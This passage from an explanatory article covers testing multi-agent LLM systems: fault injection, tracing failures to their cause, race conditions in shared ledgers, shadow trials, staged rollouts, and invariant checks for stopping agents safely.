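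The layout of the system also made a large difference. In workflows with a second path for the evidence, 53% of runs with faults succeeded, compared with about 3% in the two layouts without one. The experiment favoured the second path because it carried a copy made before the fault. When the fault affected every path, no intact copy remained. In some website administration tasks, agents could also recover by looking at the site again. Of 110 runs with a lost observation, 82 later received another table of data, and 74 of these succeeded. All 28 runs that did not receive another table failed.

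None of these faults involves two agents writing to the same record, so the experiment doesn't measure how often injection finds races. It also doesn't show how common each fault is. To make tests more realistic, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of tool faults on incidents from 1,774 software projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. It also distinguishes permanent faults from temporary and recurring ones. This helps because an agent that retries once may survive a brief fault but get stuck in a loop if the fault is permanent.

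### Tracing a failure to its cause

A failed test is much more useful if the tester can find the step that caused it. Researchers evaluate automated tools for finding that step on transcripts in which people have marked the responsible agent and step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Finding the agent is easier than finding the step, because an agent may act many times in one run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it compared was markedly less accurate at finding the step than the agent. Even if a tool correctly identifies the billing agent, the tester may still have to examine dozens of that agent's actions.

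The definition also fits races badly. In the lost update, both agents correctly read the total and added $10, so neither step is wrong by itself. A tool that has to choose one step might pick billing's write as the error because it came last, but the fault would also have occurred if support had written last. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to share responsibility for a failure, which is closer to what happens in a race.

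People don't always agree about what caused a failure. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, classified 1,196 failures from public software projects. They note that an agent that keeps repeating a failed call may be ignoring the error message or may be sending a valid request to a service that has changed, and that the two cases need different repairs. Two people independently classified 150 of the failures by whether the agent, something outside it or both were responsible. Their agreement was 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In early trials, before the researchers refined the definitions, it was about 0.3 to 0.4.

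Changing the order of the agents' reads and writes is probably a better way to test whether a race caused a fault than reading the transcript. The tester replays the failed run but delays billing's read until support has written. If the ledger now shows $20, the overlap caused the fault. Because billing now reads a different total, the tester has to call the model again from that point, and should repeat the run several times.

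Fault injection also helps because the tester already knows what went wrong. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can delay a chosen handoff and mark the delay in the trace, so testers can check whether an attribution tool finds it. But an attribution tool that finds a single injected delay may still do poorly on a real race, in which several individually harmless delays coincide.

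### Tests on live work

Testers can learn some things only from real work, such as how often two agents handle the same customer at once. A company can measure this in a trial where the agents have no write access. The agents receive real tickets and decide what to do, but the software only records the payments they propose, and employees continue to handle the customers. The records show how much time passes between an agent's read and its proposed payment, and how often another agent would have paid in that time.

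The results can mislead because the real ledger never contains the agents' proposed payments. If the support agent proposes a $10 credit, the billing agent still reads $0 an hour later, so an apparent race may only be an artifact of the trial. The company can avoid this by giving the agents a private copy of the ledger and having the software add the proposed credits to it. Feedback loops remain hard to test because customers can't respond to messages that the agents never sent.

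The next step is to release the agents to a small share of customers. If the company chooses 5% of customers and sends all their tickets to the agents, then when a customer submits two tickets at once, both will reach agents in one in 20 cases. If it instead sends a random 5% of all tickets to the agents, this will happen in only one in 400 cases, and the release could easily miss the race it is meant to reveal.

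Even then, a small release can miss conflicts over something that all customers share, such as a price list. A full release runs 20 times as many tasks as a 5% release, so about 400 times as many pairs of tasks could collide. The company should increase the share in stages and track how the number of conflicts grows. A small release can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one customer in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing in a release to 500 customers.

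During the release, software can check the invariants continuously. For the lost update, it could compare the ledger total with the credits that the payment service reports. It needs this second source because the ledger alone would show a plausible $10. Xu's experiment similarly kept a record of each change, separate from the agent software's own log. The comparison should leave out the last few minutes, or it would raise a false alarm whenever a payment had gone through but the agent had not yet updated the total.

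If the totals disagree, the software can automatically stop further credits to that customer, and after several such cases it can stop all the agents. How much this limits the damage depends on how often the check runs. If the agents grant 200 credits an hour at $10 each and the check runs every 15 minutes, they can pay out about $500 before the check detects a mismatch.

The company should also test how it stops the agents. Stopping an agent between paying a credit and updating the ledger creates the same uncertainty that Xu found after crashes. It is safer to block new tasks immediately but let the agents finish recording any payment they have started.
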